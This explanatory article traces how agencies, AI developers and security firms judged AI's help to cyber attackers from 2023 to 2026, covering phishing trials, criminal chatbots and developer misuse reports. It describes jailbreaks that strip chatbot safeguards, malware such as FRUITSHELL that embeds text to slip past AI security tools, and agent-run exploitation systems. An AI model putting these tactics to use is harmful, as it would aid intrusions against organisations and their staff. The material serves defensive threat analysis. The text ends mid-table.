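# How official and industry judgments of AI's help to cyber attackers changed, 2023 to 2026

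## What a judgment of AI cyber uplift is and who makes one

AI cyber uplift is how much better an attacker does with artificial intelligence than the same attacker would do with the tools already available. Intelligence agencies, AI developers, government testers and security companies issue judgments of it. Organisations use these judgments to decide how fast to repair their software, and AI developers use them to decide when a model needs extra safeguards or should stay unreleased.

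AI researchers use the word "uplift" more broadly. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), it most commonly means a change in human capability or performance attributable to AI access. Safety researchers apply it mainly to gains that create or increase a risk, while researchers who study human performance apply it to any measurable gain.

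### The comparison behind the word

An attacker without an AI model still has search engines, published attack tools and stolen passwords for sale. A model that merely replaces these adds little. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, applies this reasoning in its *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), where a model raises marginal risk when it is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". Amazon's safety threshold, which appears in the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), likewise covers only uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools".

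The choice of baseline can change a judgment of uplift. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, compared attackers who use AI with attackers in a world where AI gives no meaningful help, which they reconstructed largely from data two or three years old. Amazon's baseline changes over time, because a capable model that anyone can download becomes a publicly available tool, and a newer model then counts only for what it adds. The same model may therefore offer a modest gain over last year's model but a large gain over no AI at all.

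Suppose AI raises a novice's success rate from 5% to 15% of attempts, and an expert's from 60% to 65%.

| Attacker (invented figures) | Without AI | With AI | Gain in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 5% | 15% | 10 | 3.00 |
| Expert | 60% | 65% | 5 | 1.08 |

The novice gains more on both measures, but with AI still fails 85 times in 100 and succeeds less than a quarter as often as the expert. The harm to victims also depends on how much damage each success does. If a novice's success does £1,000 of damage and an expert's does £1 million, then over 100 attempts by each, AI adds ten novice successes, which do £10,000 of damage, and five expert successes, which do £5 million. Novices would have to make 500 times as many attempts as experts for the added damage to be equal.

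A large uplift can leave an attacker only a small threat if they started with very little ability. In January 2024, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, whose table of uplift lists "significant uplift (from low base)" for low-skilled attackers' phishing. Such an uplift could still add up to a serious threat if there were enough novices. The Frontier Model Forum considers it an open question how to weigh small gains for many novices against a gain that lets one actor mount a very large attack. Its members' thresholds mostly concern low-skilled attackers and generally leave out the skilled, well-resourced groups that could do the most harm.

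Success per attempt is only one of the things AI can change. Murray and colleagues split the yearly risk from a type of attack into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. In simplified form, expected yearly damage is the product of the four:

expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

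They call a higher chance of success "efficacy uplift", a larger number of attacks "volume uplift", and the ability to hit bigger and better-defended victims "target uplift". An increase in volume can matter more than an increase in skill. If the hypothetical novice gained no skill but could make 1,000 attempts in the time 100 used to take, successes would rise from 5 to 50, compared with 15 in the example above. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) makes a similar distinction between capability uplift, which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, and throughput uplift, which makes attacks faster and more numerous.

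Some official statements look contradictory without that distinction. In a November 2026 post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, NCSC staff wrote that the AI attack tools then in circulation "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to". They also credited the tools with "an uplift in capability", as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. The gain they described was in speed, cost and thoroughness. This is a gain in throughput, which counts as uplift under the definition used here.

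Developers' thresholds refer to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, but there is no agreed number for any of these words. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that each firm must use its own judgment about what they mean, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes Amazon's wording on the same grounds. Uplift studies, which compare people's performance with and without a model, could produce a figure, but the thresholds don't include one to compare it with.

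### Four claims that need different evidence

Statements about AI and hacking often run together four claims:

- Capability: a model can do a task, such as finding a flaw in a program.
- Use: attackers work with the model.
- Uplift: attackers do better because of it.
- Harm: victims suffer more.

AI capability does not guarantee use by attackers, use does not guarantee uplift, and uplift does not guarantee more harm. A model may solve hard security puzzles that no criminal ever gives it. Criminals may use a chatbot every day for translations that a free website would have done as well. Attackers may write better phishing messages while better filters stop more of them. Harm can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI, such as more people turning to crime. The NCSC's January 2024 judgment that attackers of every kind were "already using AI, to varying degrees" was a claim about use, and its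 judgments about uplift needed separate support.

Murray and colleagues tried to calculate harm from capability, using a method that relied heavily on opinion. They took models' scores on two sets of security tasks and asked nine security experts to estimate how attackers using a model of that ability would fare in one attack scenario. Language models simulating experts supplied estimates at a larger scale. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and how often they would strike, than about chances of success. The resulting risk models showed added risk from the AI of the time in seven of nine scenarios, though the team advised against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The team also assumed that attackers had full access to a model's dangerous abilities, without safeguards, so the work did not test actual use.

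### Attack stages and basic security terms

Security specialists describe an intrusion as a chain of stages, broadly reconnaissance (researching the target for a way in), gaining access, moving through the network, and taking data or causing damage. Attackers often gain access by social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information). The most common form is phishing, the sending of deceptive messages. Some frameworks divide intrusions more finely. The Cyber Kill Chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven stages, and MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, has 14 "tactics". Real attackers skip stages, repeat them and change their order.

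The benefit of help at one stage depends on the other stages. Suppose another attacker gets into a network on 30% of attempts and, once inside, reaches valuable data 10% of the time, for an overall success rate of 3%. AI that doubles the rate of entry doubles the overall rate to 6%. But if the attacker doesn't know how to get beyond the first computer, the overall rate is zero with or without that help. Rodriguez and colleagues call the stages that most hinder attackers bottlenecks. They argue that AI's main danger is that it makes stages that used to demand long work or rare skill much easier.

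A vulnerability is a flaw in software or in the way its owner has set it up, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Vulnerability discovery means finding flaws, and exploit development means turning a known flaw into a working attack. The research group Epoch AI warns against confusing the two skills in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), because a model may be much better than its predecessors at building exploits without being much better at finding flaws. A rise in the number of new flaws found is not enough to show that models have become better at finding them, since the number may also rise because companies spend more on looking. Such counts usually rely on CVEs (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the entries in the standard public catalogue of known flaws.

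A zero-day is a flaw for which no fix exists, usually because the software's maker does not know about it. Once the maker issues a fix, the flaw becomes an N-day, which is public but still exploitable on systems that nobody has updated. AI that speeds up attacks on N-days mainly endangers organisations that are slow to update, while AI that finds zero-days also endangers those that update promptly. Organisations have little time to fix even known flaws. The NCSC wrote in its May 2025 assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, that the time between disclosure and exploitation had shrunk to days.

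An agent is an AI model that plans and takes a series of actions with software tools, with little or no human direction between steps. It runs commands itself and uses each result to choose the next one, whereas a chatbot suggests commands for a person to run. An agentic offensive framework is software, often built for authorised security testing, that lets a model run attack tools as an agent. In an agent-executed intrusion, agents do most of the technical steps while people choose the targets or approve key decisions. Full automation would remove those human roles too, and most of the Forum's members treat full or nearly full automation as a danger threshold.

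### The probability yardstick

British intelligence assessors tie their words for likelihood to a fixed scale, the probability yardstick. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives these approximate ranges:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to below 50% |
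| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to below 100% |

The gaps between the ranges are part of the official scale. Assessors prefer words to numbers because most intelligence judgments do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would suggest too much precision. They separately rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. An assessor can therefore call an event highly likely but have low confidence in that judgment.

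In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of its annual review for 2026, the NCSC judges, for example, that AI is "unlikely" to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally and "highly likely" to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. On the yardstick, "unlikely" means a chance of roughly one in four to one in three, which is more than many readers would guess. The yardstick covers only the probability that a statement is true, so an almost certain increase in attacks may still be slight. The words that assessors use for the size of an uplift have no numerical scale.

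### Who issues the judgments and what they can see

Cyber and intelligence agencies draw on the widest range of material. The NCSC states in its November 2026 assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, that it combines classified intelligence with industry, academic and public sources. Outsiders cannot inspect the classified material, so when an agency changes its judgment, they often cannot tell whether it did so because of new secret intelligence or public company announcements.

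AI developers can see what people ask of their models and what the models produce. Rodriguez and colleagues, for example, could draw on records of how known state-linked hacking groups from more than 20 countries had used Google's Gemini. But developers see little of what happens outside their own services. A request for malicious code does not show whether the code worked or whether anyone attacked with it, and attackers can turn to models that run on their own computers or buy access through illegal resellers. Firms fill some of these gaps by sharing information on threats, through channels such as the one the Frontier Model Forum describes in its testimony *The AI Security Landscape*. Developers also have a commercial interest in how powerful and how safe their products appear.

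Government testers examine models under controlled conditions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models capture-the-flag tasks, security puzzles in which the solver breaks into a prepared system and retrieves a hidden string. It also runs cyber ranges, simulated networks on which a model must complete a whole chain of steps. Testers can repeat a trial under the same conditions and compare models, which nobody can do with real crimes. The results are evidence of what a model can do, but they do not show who is using it or how it would fare against a company whose staff are watching for intruders.

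Security companies see attacks from the victim's side. Mandiant, which Google owns, investigates breaches and reconstructs their timelines from the traces attackers leave. Those traces may show what happened on a network but not whether a person or a model wrote the phishing message or chose the next command, unless the attacker leaves the AI tool's records behind. The companies' clients are also not a random sample of victims, and firms that sell protection benefit when people are alarmed. Independent groups such as Epoch AI can compare the evidence from all these sources, but they depend heavily on what the others choose to publish.

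### The change from 2023 to 2026

In 2023 and early 2024, officials and companies mostly judged that AI played a limited role, helping attackers with phishing and research on targets. By May 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected the most significant development to come from AI's use in finding and exploiting software flaws, though it still thought fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before 2027. In April 2026, NCSC New Zealand's *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* treated AI's ability to find vulnerabilities as already demonstrated. By November the UK agency was reporting a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, and on 1 December it published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

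## Why the first verdicts of 2023 and 2024 were about phishing

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it hired outside security experts to test how much the model could help an attacker. OpenAI published their findings at the time, and these were an early judgment of uplift because the experts compared GPT-4 with the tools attackers already had. They found no uplift at most stages of an attack. GPT-4 was no better than existing tools for reconnaissance, exploiting flaws or moving through a network, and it was worse at finding new flaws. It could explain a flaw if the program was short enough to fit in its context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), but it was poor at building exploits and tended to make things up.

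Phishing was the main exception, though only a partial one. GPT-4 struggled to list targets or use recent information about them, so the experts did not consider it a ready-made upgrade for social engineering. But when a person supplied the background on a target, the model drafted realistic messages, and one expert used it to write emails to the employees of a particular company.

### What officials said

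US officials made a similar distinction at first. On 11 April 2023 Rob Joyce, then director of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, said that AI would not replace hackers in the near term but would make those who used it more effective (Federal Times, *AI tools like ChatGPT likely to empower hacks, NSA cyber boss warns*, 2023). According to CSIS's transcript, *A Conversation on Cybersecurity with NSA's Rob Joyce*, he said that no one could give ChatGPT a piece of software and have it "find all the zero-day exploits". He expected AI to speed up attackers' work and help foreign attackers write phishing messages in believable English.

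By January 2024 the officials' claims went beyond phishing. At a conference at Fordham University in New York, Joyce said that one of the first things attackers were doing with AI was improving the English in their messages to victims. He also said that "less capable people" had begun to use it to guide the technical side of their hacking, according to Fordham Now's *Hackers Use AI to Improve English, Says NSA Official*. James Smith, who led the FBI's New York office, went further, saying that the FBI was already seeing more intrusions because AI had lowered the technical barriers, as Cohen (2024) reported in *AI advances risk facilitating cyber crime, top US officials say*. Neither account of the conference includes a case or a count to support his claim that AI had increased intrusions.

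Written assessments were more cautious about the technical stages. In an assessment the same month, the NCSC judged that AI gave low-skilled attackers a significant uplift in phishing. In February 2024 the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council think tank, examined each stage of an attack in *Hacking with AI*. It concluded that AI helped most clearly with social engineering, for skilled and unskilled attackers alike, and that faster gathering of public information would also help, especially for attackers with few resources. It found less evidence that AI gave attackers meaningful new abilities at other stages, and language models did not appear to outperform existing tools at finding flaws.

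### WormGPT, FraudGPT and their publicity

Much of the public alarm of 2023 concerned chatbots that sellers advertised to criminals. A programmer announced WormGPT on the forum Hack Forums in March 2023 and released it in June, at €100 a month or €550 a year. In July the security company SlashNext had it write an email to trick an employee into paying a fake invoice, and called the results "unsettling". Trustwave's *WormGPT and FraudGPT* notes that many news publications showed that one sample. On 18 July the magazine Dazed ran Mahirova's *What is Worm GPT?* (2023), whose headline called the chatbot the AI behind a "recent wave of cyberattacks".

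WormGPT's maker told Krebs on Security (2023) that roughly 200 customers had paid for it and that it ran on GPT-J 6B, a small model that anyone could download. He said it had "no difference from any other uncensored AI", or from ChatGPT with a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards). He stopped selling it on 8 August 2023, blaming media exposure.

FraudGPT may not have been a separate model. A Telegram channel offered it from July 2023 for $90 a month, alongside services called DarkBARD, DarkBERT and DarkGPT, and claimed more than 3,000 successful users. The channel had removed the offers by August. In *Hype vs. Reality*, a study for the security company Trend Micro, Sancho and Ciancaglini found advertisements and demonstration videos but no proof that any of the four worked. They suspected that the services passed customers' requests to ChatGPT or Google's Bard through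 stolen accounts, with a jailbreak added. In May 2024, according to SecurityWeek (2024), Trend Micro still counted WormGPT as the only criminal language model it had found. By then, sellers were offering jailbreaks for ordinary chatbots instead.

Criminals were less excited about AI than the press was. The security company Sophos examined four dark-web forums for *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs*, published in November 2023, and found much scepticism. One of its data scientists said in TechRadar's *AI and ChatGPT are scary, according to cybercriminals* that two of the forums had only 100 posts about AI, compared with 1,000 about cryptocurrency over the same period. A year later, Sophos' *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)* reported only a slight shift. Forum posts are a weak measure of use, since criminals don't need to announce that ChatGPT wrote an email, but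 they don't support the idea of a wave of attacks.

Some criminals did use ordinary chatbots, and for more than phishing. Sancho and Ciancaglini found malware developers asking ChatGPT for pieces of code, which the developers then built into their programs. The researchers also found that in April 2023 the maker of GoMailPro, a bulk-mail program popular with spammers, had advertised a ChatGPT feature for drafting messages.

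### The phishing trials

Researchers could measure phishing directly by sending people harmless imitations and counting how many clicked. In 2023 IBM's X-Force Red, a team that attacks clients' systems to test them, compared a phishing email written by ChatGPT with one written by its own specialists. Each email went to more than 800 employees of a healthcare company. ChatGPT needed five prompts and five minutes, while the specialists usually take about 16 hours to write an email. Futurism's *Phishing Trip* reports a click rate of 14% for the specialists' email and 11% for ChatGPT's. Employees also reported the ChatGPT email as suspicious more often.

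With groups of that size, a gap of three percentage points is only borderline statistically significant. IBM also tested just one email of each kind, so the result may reflect those particular emails more than a general difference between human and AI writing. The specialists searched LinkedIn, the employer-review site Glassdoor and the company's blog, and built their email around a real staff wellness programme. ChatGPT was asked only about the general worries of healthcare workers, and wrote a message about career advancement with a long, awkward subject line.

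The next year Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, automated the research as well. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to a particular person or small group. Their tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o to search the web for each target and write a profile, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to turn the profile into an email. The team recruited 101 people around universities, offered them a $5 gift card or donation, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. It split them at random into four groups:

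- Adapted spam, used as the control, drew clicks from 12%.
- An email by human experts drew 54%.
- Fully automated AI emails drew 54%.
- AI emails that a person could correct drew 56%.

The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. Doing the same work by hand for four targets took the researchers about 34 minutes per target. The automated process cost roughly four cents per email.

Heiding and colleagues' sample is too small to establish their conclusion that AI now performed on par with human experts. Each group had about 25 members, so 54% is 13 or 14 people, and the data are consistent with a true gap of more than 25 percentage points in either direction. The lead over the control group is too big to be chance, but its size depends on the control email. Mail services had blocked the original spam, so the team toned it down until it got through. The human experts sent their whole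 group the same invitation to join research projects, whereas the AI wrote to each person about that person's own work.

Much of the rise from IBM's 11% to Heiding's 54% for AI-written emails must come from the people and the setting rather than a year of progress in AI, because the rate for human-written emails rose almost as steeply, from 14% to 54%. Heiding's participants had signed up to receive emails, and many were students or researchers who would find an offer of research work attractive. IBM's were employees of one company. IBM's specialists also had information about the company that ChatGPT lacked, whereas in Heiding's trial the AI had more information about each recipient than the human writers used.

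An earlier trial by Heiding's team, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), compared phishing emails written by GPT-4 with emails by people who followed a set of rules for making phishing credible and relevant. The AI emails reached click rates of up to 44% and the human ones up to 79%. Human writers did better in both 2023 trials. The case for AI phishing at that time was based on speed, cost and good English.

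### Later measurements

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of personalised AI phishing. It tested 7,741 employees of a German university as part of the university's security training. The AI system started with only email addresses, searched the web, wrote a profile of each person and composed an email. For comparison, a senior researcher with access to the same information wrote 100 personal emails by hand, with seven minutes for each. Other staff received one of two generic messages, one written by a person and one by AI.

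| Trial | Recipients | Clicks on AI emails | Clicks on human-written emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2023 | About 1,600 healthcare employees | 11% | 14% |
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, 2023 | 112 participants | Up to 44% | Up to 79% |
| Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | 101 people recruited around universities | 54% | 54% (experts), 12% (adapted spam) |
| Czybik and colleagues, 2026 | 7,741 university staff | 10.0% (personal), 3.7% (generic) | 24.2% (personal), 4.1% (generic) |

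With equal information, the human writer did more than twice as well as the AI. AI also gave no advantage in generic phishing. Its benefit was personalising thousands of messages for about three cents each, which Czybik and colleagues report almost tripled the click rate compared with generic emails. The like-for-like gain is probably smaller, because most of the generic emails went to staff with no information about them online, who may differ in other ways from those who could be sent a personal email. When the team sent generic emails to some staff who did have a public profile, click rates were as high as 7.6%.

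Staff with the most public information about them clicked least. The team suggests this was partly because the models paraphrased long profiles into vaguer emails.

Other features of the trial raised or lowered the rates. The university warned staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably made them more careful. It also agreed to let the emails past its spam filter, although the filter flagged only one of 3,949 when the team later tested it on its emails. The AI models were small enough to run on the team's own hardware (the largest had 14 billion parameters), and ChatGPT produced better profiles in a small side test. The result is therefore a poor guide to what the best models of 2026 could do.

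The uplift again depends on the baseline. At seven minutes an email, the human writer could produce eight or nine an hour and expect about two clicks. The AI system took 45 seconds an email on a single graphics processor, which gives 80 emails and about eight clicks an hour. An attacker who switched to the AI system from writing each message by hand would get fewer clicks per email but send more emails, while one who switched from sending everybody the same template would get more clicks per email.

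Other recent papers add less new evidence than their dates suggest. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) is the journal version of the 2024 trial, with the same click rates. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) had people rate emails that AI had written from targets' social media posts. The raters found these emails somewhat more realistic than another group found a set of real phishing emails, and they were less suspicious of emails that seemed more personal. These are opinions given in a study, and people may behave differently with their own inboxes.

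None of these trials followed an attack beyond the click. When Heiding and colleagues estimated criminals' profits, they found no credible figure for how often a click leads to money, so they used conversion rates from legitimate marketing. Their estimate for a fully automated attacker on US wages ranged from a loss of $11 an hour to a profit of $310, depending only on the conversion rate.

The 2023 judgment about phishing has therefore partly held up. AI now makes personalized phishing cheap enough to send to thousands of people, whereas GPT-4 needed a person to research the targets. The evidence that AI writes better lures than a skilled human is still weak. The trials also did not test how much AI helps foreign criminals with poor English, the attackers who most worried officials in 2023. All of the trials compared AI with practised writers or ready-made templates, and none compared the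 same attacker with and without AI.

### From good lures to "mostly phishing"

To conclude that AI mostly helps attackers with phishing, one has to know both that it can write a good phishing email and that it helps little at other stages of an attack. In 2023 there was good reason to think it helped little with discovering new flaws. OpenAI's experts had tested GPT-4 and found it worse than existing tools for this, and DFRLab reached a similar view of language models a year later.

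The evidence on exploit development was less solid. In April 2024, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* reported a test in which GPT-4, acting as an agent, tried to exploit a small set of real, already public flaws. It succeeded with 87% of them, all but two. On flaws published after its training data ended, which it could not have memorised, it succeeded with nine of 11. A year earlier, OpenAI's experts had found GPT-4 poor at building exploits. Later versions of GPT-4 may have been better, and the set of flaws was different, but the contrast suggests that the early verdict was partly due to how people had used the model.

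The same test shows that the limits of the time were real. GPT-3.5, every open model the team tried and two standard security scanners all scored zero. A criminal with a small downloadable model like the one behind WormGPT would probably have got little help with exploits. The test did not overturn the judgment about zero-days, because the flaws it used were already public.

Phishing was also much easier to observe than other kinds of AI help to attackers. Anyone can read a phishing email and judge whether it is convincing, and a newspaper can print one. Testing whether people click takes a list of addresses and a link that records visits. Testers need vulnerable systems, specialist skill and a program that lets the model act to find out whether it can break into software, and few people had built such programs in 2023. Victims also see little sign of AI help with code or reconnaissance,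 and Microsoft and OpenAI did not disclose how state-linked hackers had used their models until February 2024.

Even for phishing, the early verdict was based more on what models could do than on observed attacks. When IBM published its trial in 2023, it wrote that X-Force had not seen wide-scale use of generative AI in current campaigns, though some may have gone unnoticed.

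## What AI developers saw attackers do with their models

When AI developers find hackers among their users, they can see from the conversation records what those hackers wanted from AI. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors*, both published on 14 February 2024, used such records to describe the activity of state-linked hacking groups. OpenAI concluded that its models offered attackers only "limited, incremental capabilities". By November 2026, Google was reporting an attack that AI had carried out from start to finish.

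### How a misuse report is made

A report based on accounts usually takes four steps:

1. Investigators find an account. A model's safety systems may flag its requests, or investigators may match it to a hacking group they already know. For the first disclosure Microsoft did the matching. It tracked more than 300 groups and the internet infrastructure they used, and it told OpenAI what it saw coming from there.
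2. The investigators review the account's conversations, sort the requests by task and judge what the user was trying to achieve. OpenAI's staff use the company's own models to help.
3. The company closes the account. Google also uses what it has learned to train Gemini, its family of models, to refuse similar requests.
4. The company publishes a selection of cases, often with a verdict on whether AI has given attackers anything new.

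Matching is less likely to find groups that are new to investigators or have changed their infrastructure. The verdicts are also mostly about novelty, so they can leave out gains in throughput, which count as uplift too.

### "Limited, incremental" help in 2024

The February 2024 disclosure covered two groups from China and one each from Russia, Iran and North Korea. All five sought help with code or scripts, and three wrote text apparently meant for phishing. Iran's Crimson Sandstorm drafted a message to lure prominent feminists to a website it had built. North Korea's Emerald Sleet looked for defence experts and asked about publicly known software flaws. Russia's Forest Blizzard, a military intelligence unit, researched satellite communications and radar. China's Salmon Typhoon used the models much like a search engine, and a model refused its request for code that seemed malicious.

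Even in the earliest account records, hackers asked AI for help with coding more often than with phishing, although the coding tasks were basic.

Microsoft wrote that the two companies had "not yet observed particularly novel or unique AI-enabled attack or abuse techniques". They had also found no significant attacks that used the models they monitored closely. Microsoft described AI as "another productivity tool" for attackers.

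OpenAI's phrase "limited, incremental capabilities" came from earlier tests in which outside experts compared GPT-4 with non-AI tools, not from the accounts. OpenAI credited "our findings" in the summary at the top of its page, but credited those tests in the text below. It wrote only that the five groups' activities were "consistent with" the tests. This is weak support, because a hacker's request for help with a script does not show how well the same hacker would have managed with a search engine.

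OpenAI's later reports covered more than hacking. *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024), published in October during a year of many elections, dealt with covert influence operations as well as state-linked hackers. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), published in February, described two operations that appeared to come from China. One seemed to be for surveillance, and the other produced anti-American articles in Spanish. Because the reports include operations like these, the number of operations they list is a poor guide to how many intruders use AI.

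### "Not yet developing novel capabilities"

Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, published in January 2025, covered many more groups. More than 40 state-linked groups from at least 20 countries had used Gemini, according to SC Media's *Google reveals Gemini AI use by more than 40 state-sponsored APTs*. They included 20 from China, more than ten from Iran and nine from North Korea, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Gemini AI Successfully Defends Against Hackers*. The Iranian groups used Gemini most, and one of them, APT42, accounted for more than 30% of Iranian use.

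The Hacker News' *AI for Cyber Operations* (2025) reports that the groups wanted Gemini to research targets and publicly known flaws, help with code, and suggest ways to avoid detection inside a network. Google concluded that attackers were "finding productivity gains but not yet developing novel capabilities", and added that AI was "not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be".

Google and Microsoft were looking at different services, and Microsoft had described its five groups as a sample, so the rise from five groups to more than 40 does not show that use grew eightfold. The similarity of the tasks is more informative, because companies with different models found much the same thing a year apart.

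Google's January report concerned the Gemini web application, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Nation State Backed Groups Using AI for Malicious Purposes* (2025). People type requests into a web application themselves, while software can send them automatically through an API (an interface for other programs). Google found much of the evidence for its next verdict in API use.

### Malware that queries a language model

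On 5 November 2025, in Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), the company's Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) announced a change. Attackers were no longer using AI "just for productivity gains", it wrote, but were "deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations". It listed five malicious programs:

| Program | Part played by AI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRUITSHELL | Contains text meant to get it past AI-based security tools | Seen in operations |
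| PROMPTSTEAL | Has a model write commands that collect documents and system information | Seen in operations |
| QUIETVAULT | Uses AI tools already on the victim's computer to look for more secrets to steal | Seen in operations |
| PROMPTFLUX | Asks Gemini to rewrite its code so that antivirus software misses it | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Has a model write scripts during a ransomware attack, which encrypts the victim's files | Experimental |

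The most important case was PROMPTSTEAL, malware that Google found the Russian group APT28 using against Ukraine in June 2025. It was the first time Google had seen malware query a language model in a live operation. PROMPTSTEAL sent a written request to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), through the hosting platform Hugging Face. It then ran whatever commands came back, whereas ordinary malware carries its commands inside it. APT28 overlaps with the group Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard, which, according to the 2024 disclosure, had asked for help with basic scripts.

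PROMPTSTEAL's method was new, but it probably gave attackers little extra help. Malware could copy documents and gather system information long before language models existed. Security software may find it harder to recognise commands newly written by a model, but the program stops working properly if it loses access to that model. Google did not report how PROMPTSTEAL's results compared with those of ordinary malware.

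The experimental programs were even weaker evidence. PROMPTFLUX's author had disabled the part that would have replaced its own code, and Google judged that the program could not compromise a device or network in that state.

Google based its new verdict mainly on the malware, and the activity in its account records had changed much less. One suspected Chinese group used Gemini for help at several stages of an intrusion, including on cloud systems it did not know well. A North Korean group used it to write messages in Spanish and to try to develop code for stealing cryptocurrency. Google wrote that the activity in both cases resembled its January findings of productivity gains rather than novel capabilities.

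In a short announcement the same day, Google (2025) described the change less strongly, saying that attackers were "experimenting with novel AI-enabled operations". Sandra Joyce, the vice-president in charge of Google Threat Intelligence, also wrote that they were "experimenting with deploying" the new malware. The milder wording fits the evidence better, because only PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT had used a model in real operations.

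### Google's verdicts in 2026

The February edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was more cautious. Google had not yet seen state-linked groups achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". That is a stricter test than the "novel capabilities" in its January 2025 assessment, so Google could again report a negative finding even though it had reported novel malware in between.

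The same edition contained better evidence that attackers acted on what they got from Gemini. A group that Google calls UNC6418 used the model to look for email addresses and account details, and soon afterwards targeted all of those accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. A Chinese group, Temp.HEX, used Gemini to compile information on people in Pakistan and later included similar targets there in its campaign, though Google did not see it target anyone directly as a result of the research. These cases connect AI use to attacks, but they don't establish uplift, because both groups might have found the same information without AI.

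In May 2026 Google changed its language again, describing a move towards "industrial-scale application of generative models". The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combined records from Gemini with Mandiant's investigations of breaches and other research. Four findings stood out:

- Criminals had planned a mass attack with a zero-day exploit that Google believed they had developed with AI, the first such case it had identified. Google may have stopped them before they used it.
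- APT45, a North Korean group, had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits. Google judged that the resulting collection would be "impractical to manage without AI assistance".
- A suspected Chinese group had used agentic offensive frameworks against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform.
- PROMPTSPY, malware for Android phones, sent Gemini descriptions of what was on the screen and then tapped and swiped as the model directed.

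Google had "high confidence" that AI had helped both to find the zero-day and to build the exploit. Its evidence that AI helped build the exploit is stronger. The script contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, which are typical of code from a language model but reveal little about how the flaw was found. As evidence that AI helped find it, Google cited the type of flaw, a mistake in the program's logic that models are good at finding and conventional scanners tend to miss. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication (a second check after the password), so the attackers would still have needed valid login details.

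APT45's case is closer to a judgment of uplift than most in these reports, because Google compared the group's work with what the group could have done without AI. However, the comparison is an analyst's opinion, and the gain it describes is mainly in volume. In the same edition, Google noted that attackers, like other users, still used language models most often for research and troubleshooting.

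By September Google was reporting faster, more automated operations. According to CyberInsider, one criminal took less than six hours to build and launch a large campaign to steal login details, using several agents together. There is no matching figure for how long the same criminal would have taken without the agents.

The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was subtitled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. It described a system, which Google named exploit_agent, that Russian-speaking hackers had used against French media, entertainment and education websites. The system watched for updates to widely used software, worked out which flaw each update fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) quoted Google as writing that attackers had automated discovery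 and exploitation "without a human in the loop for the first time".

That claim needs two qualifications. The flaws were N-days that the system learned of from the makers' own fixes, so it did not show that AI could find zero-days for attackers unaided. People also still had a role before the attack, since the code included a file with instructions on where the user should enter the keys that gave the system access to AI models.

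Mancini (2026) reported in The Hill that Google publicly rated the threat at "Stage 5", in which AI models carry out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. The rating may describe attackers' activity in general, which would explain why it differs from the claim about exploit_agent.

| Date | Company | Wording | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Microsoft | No "particularly novel or unique" techniques | Accounts of five state-linked groups |
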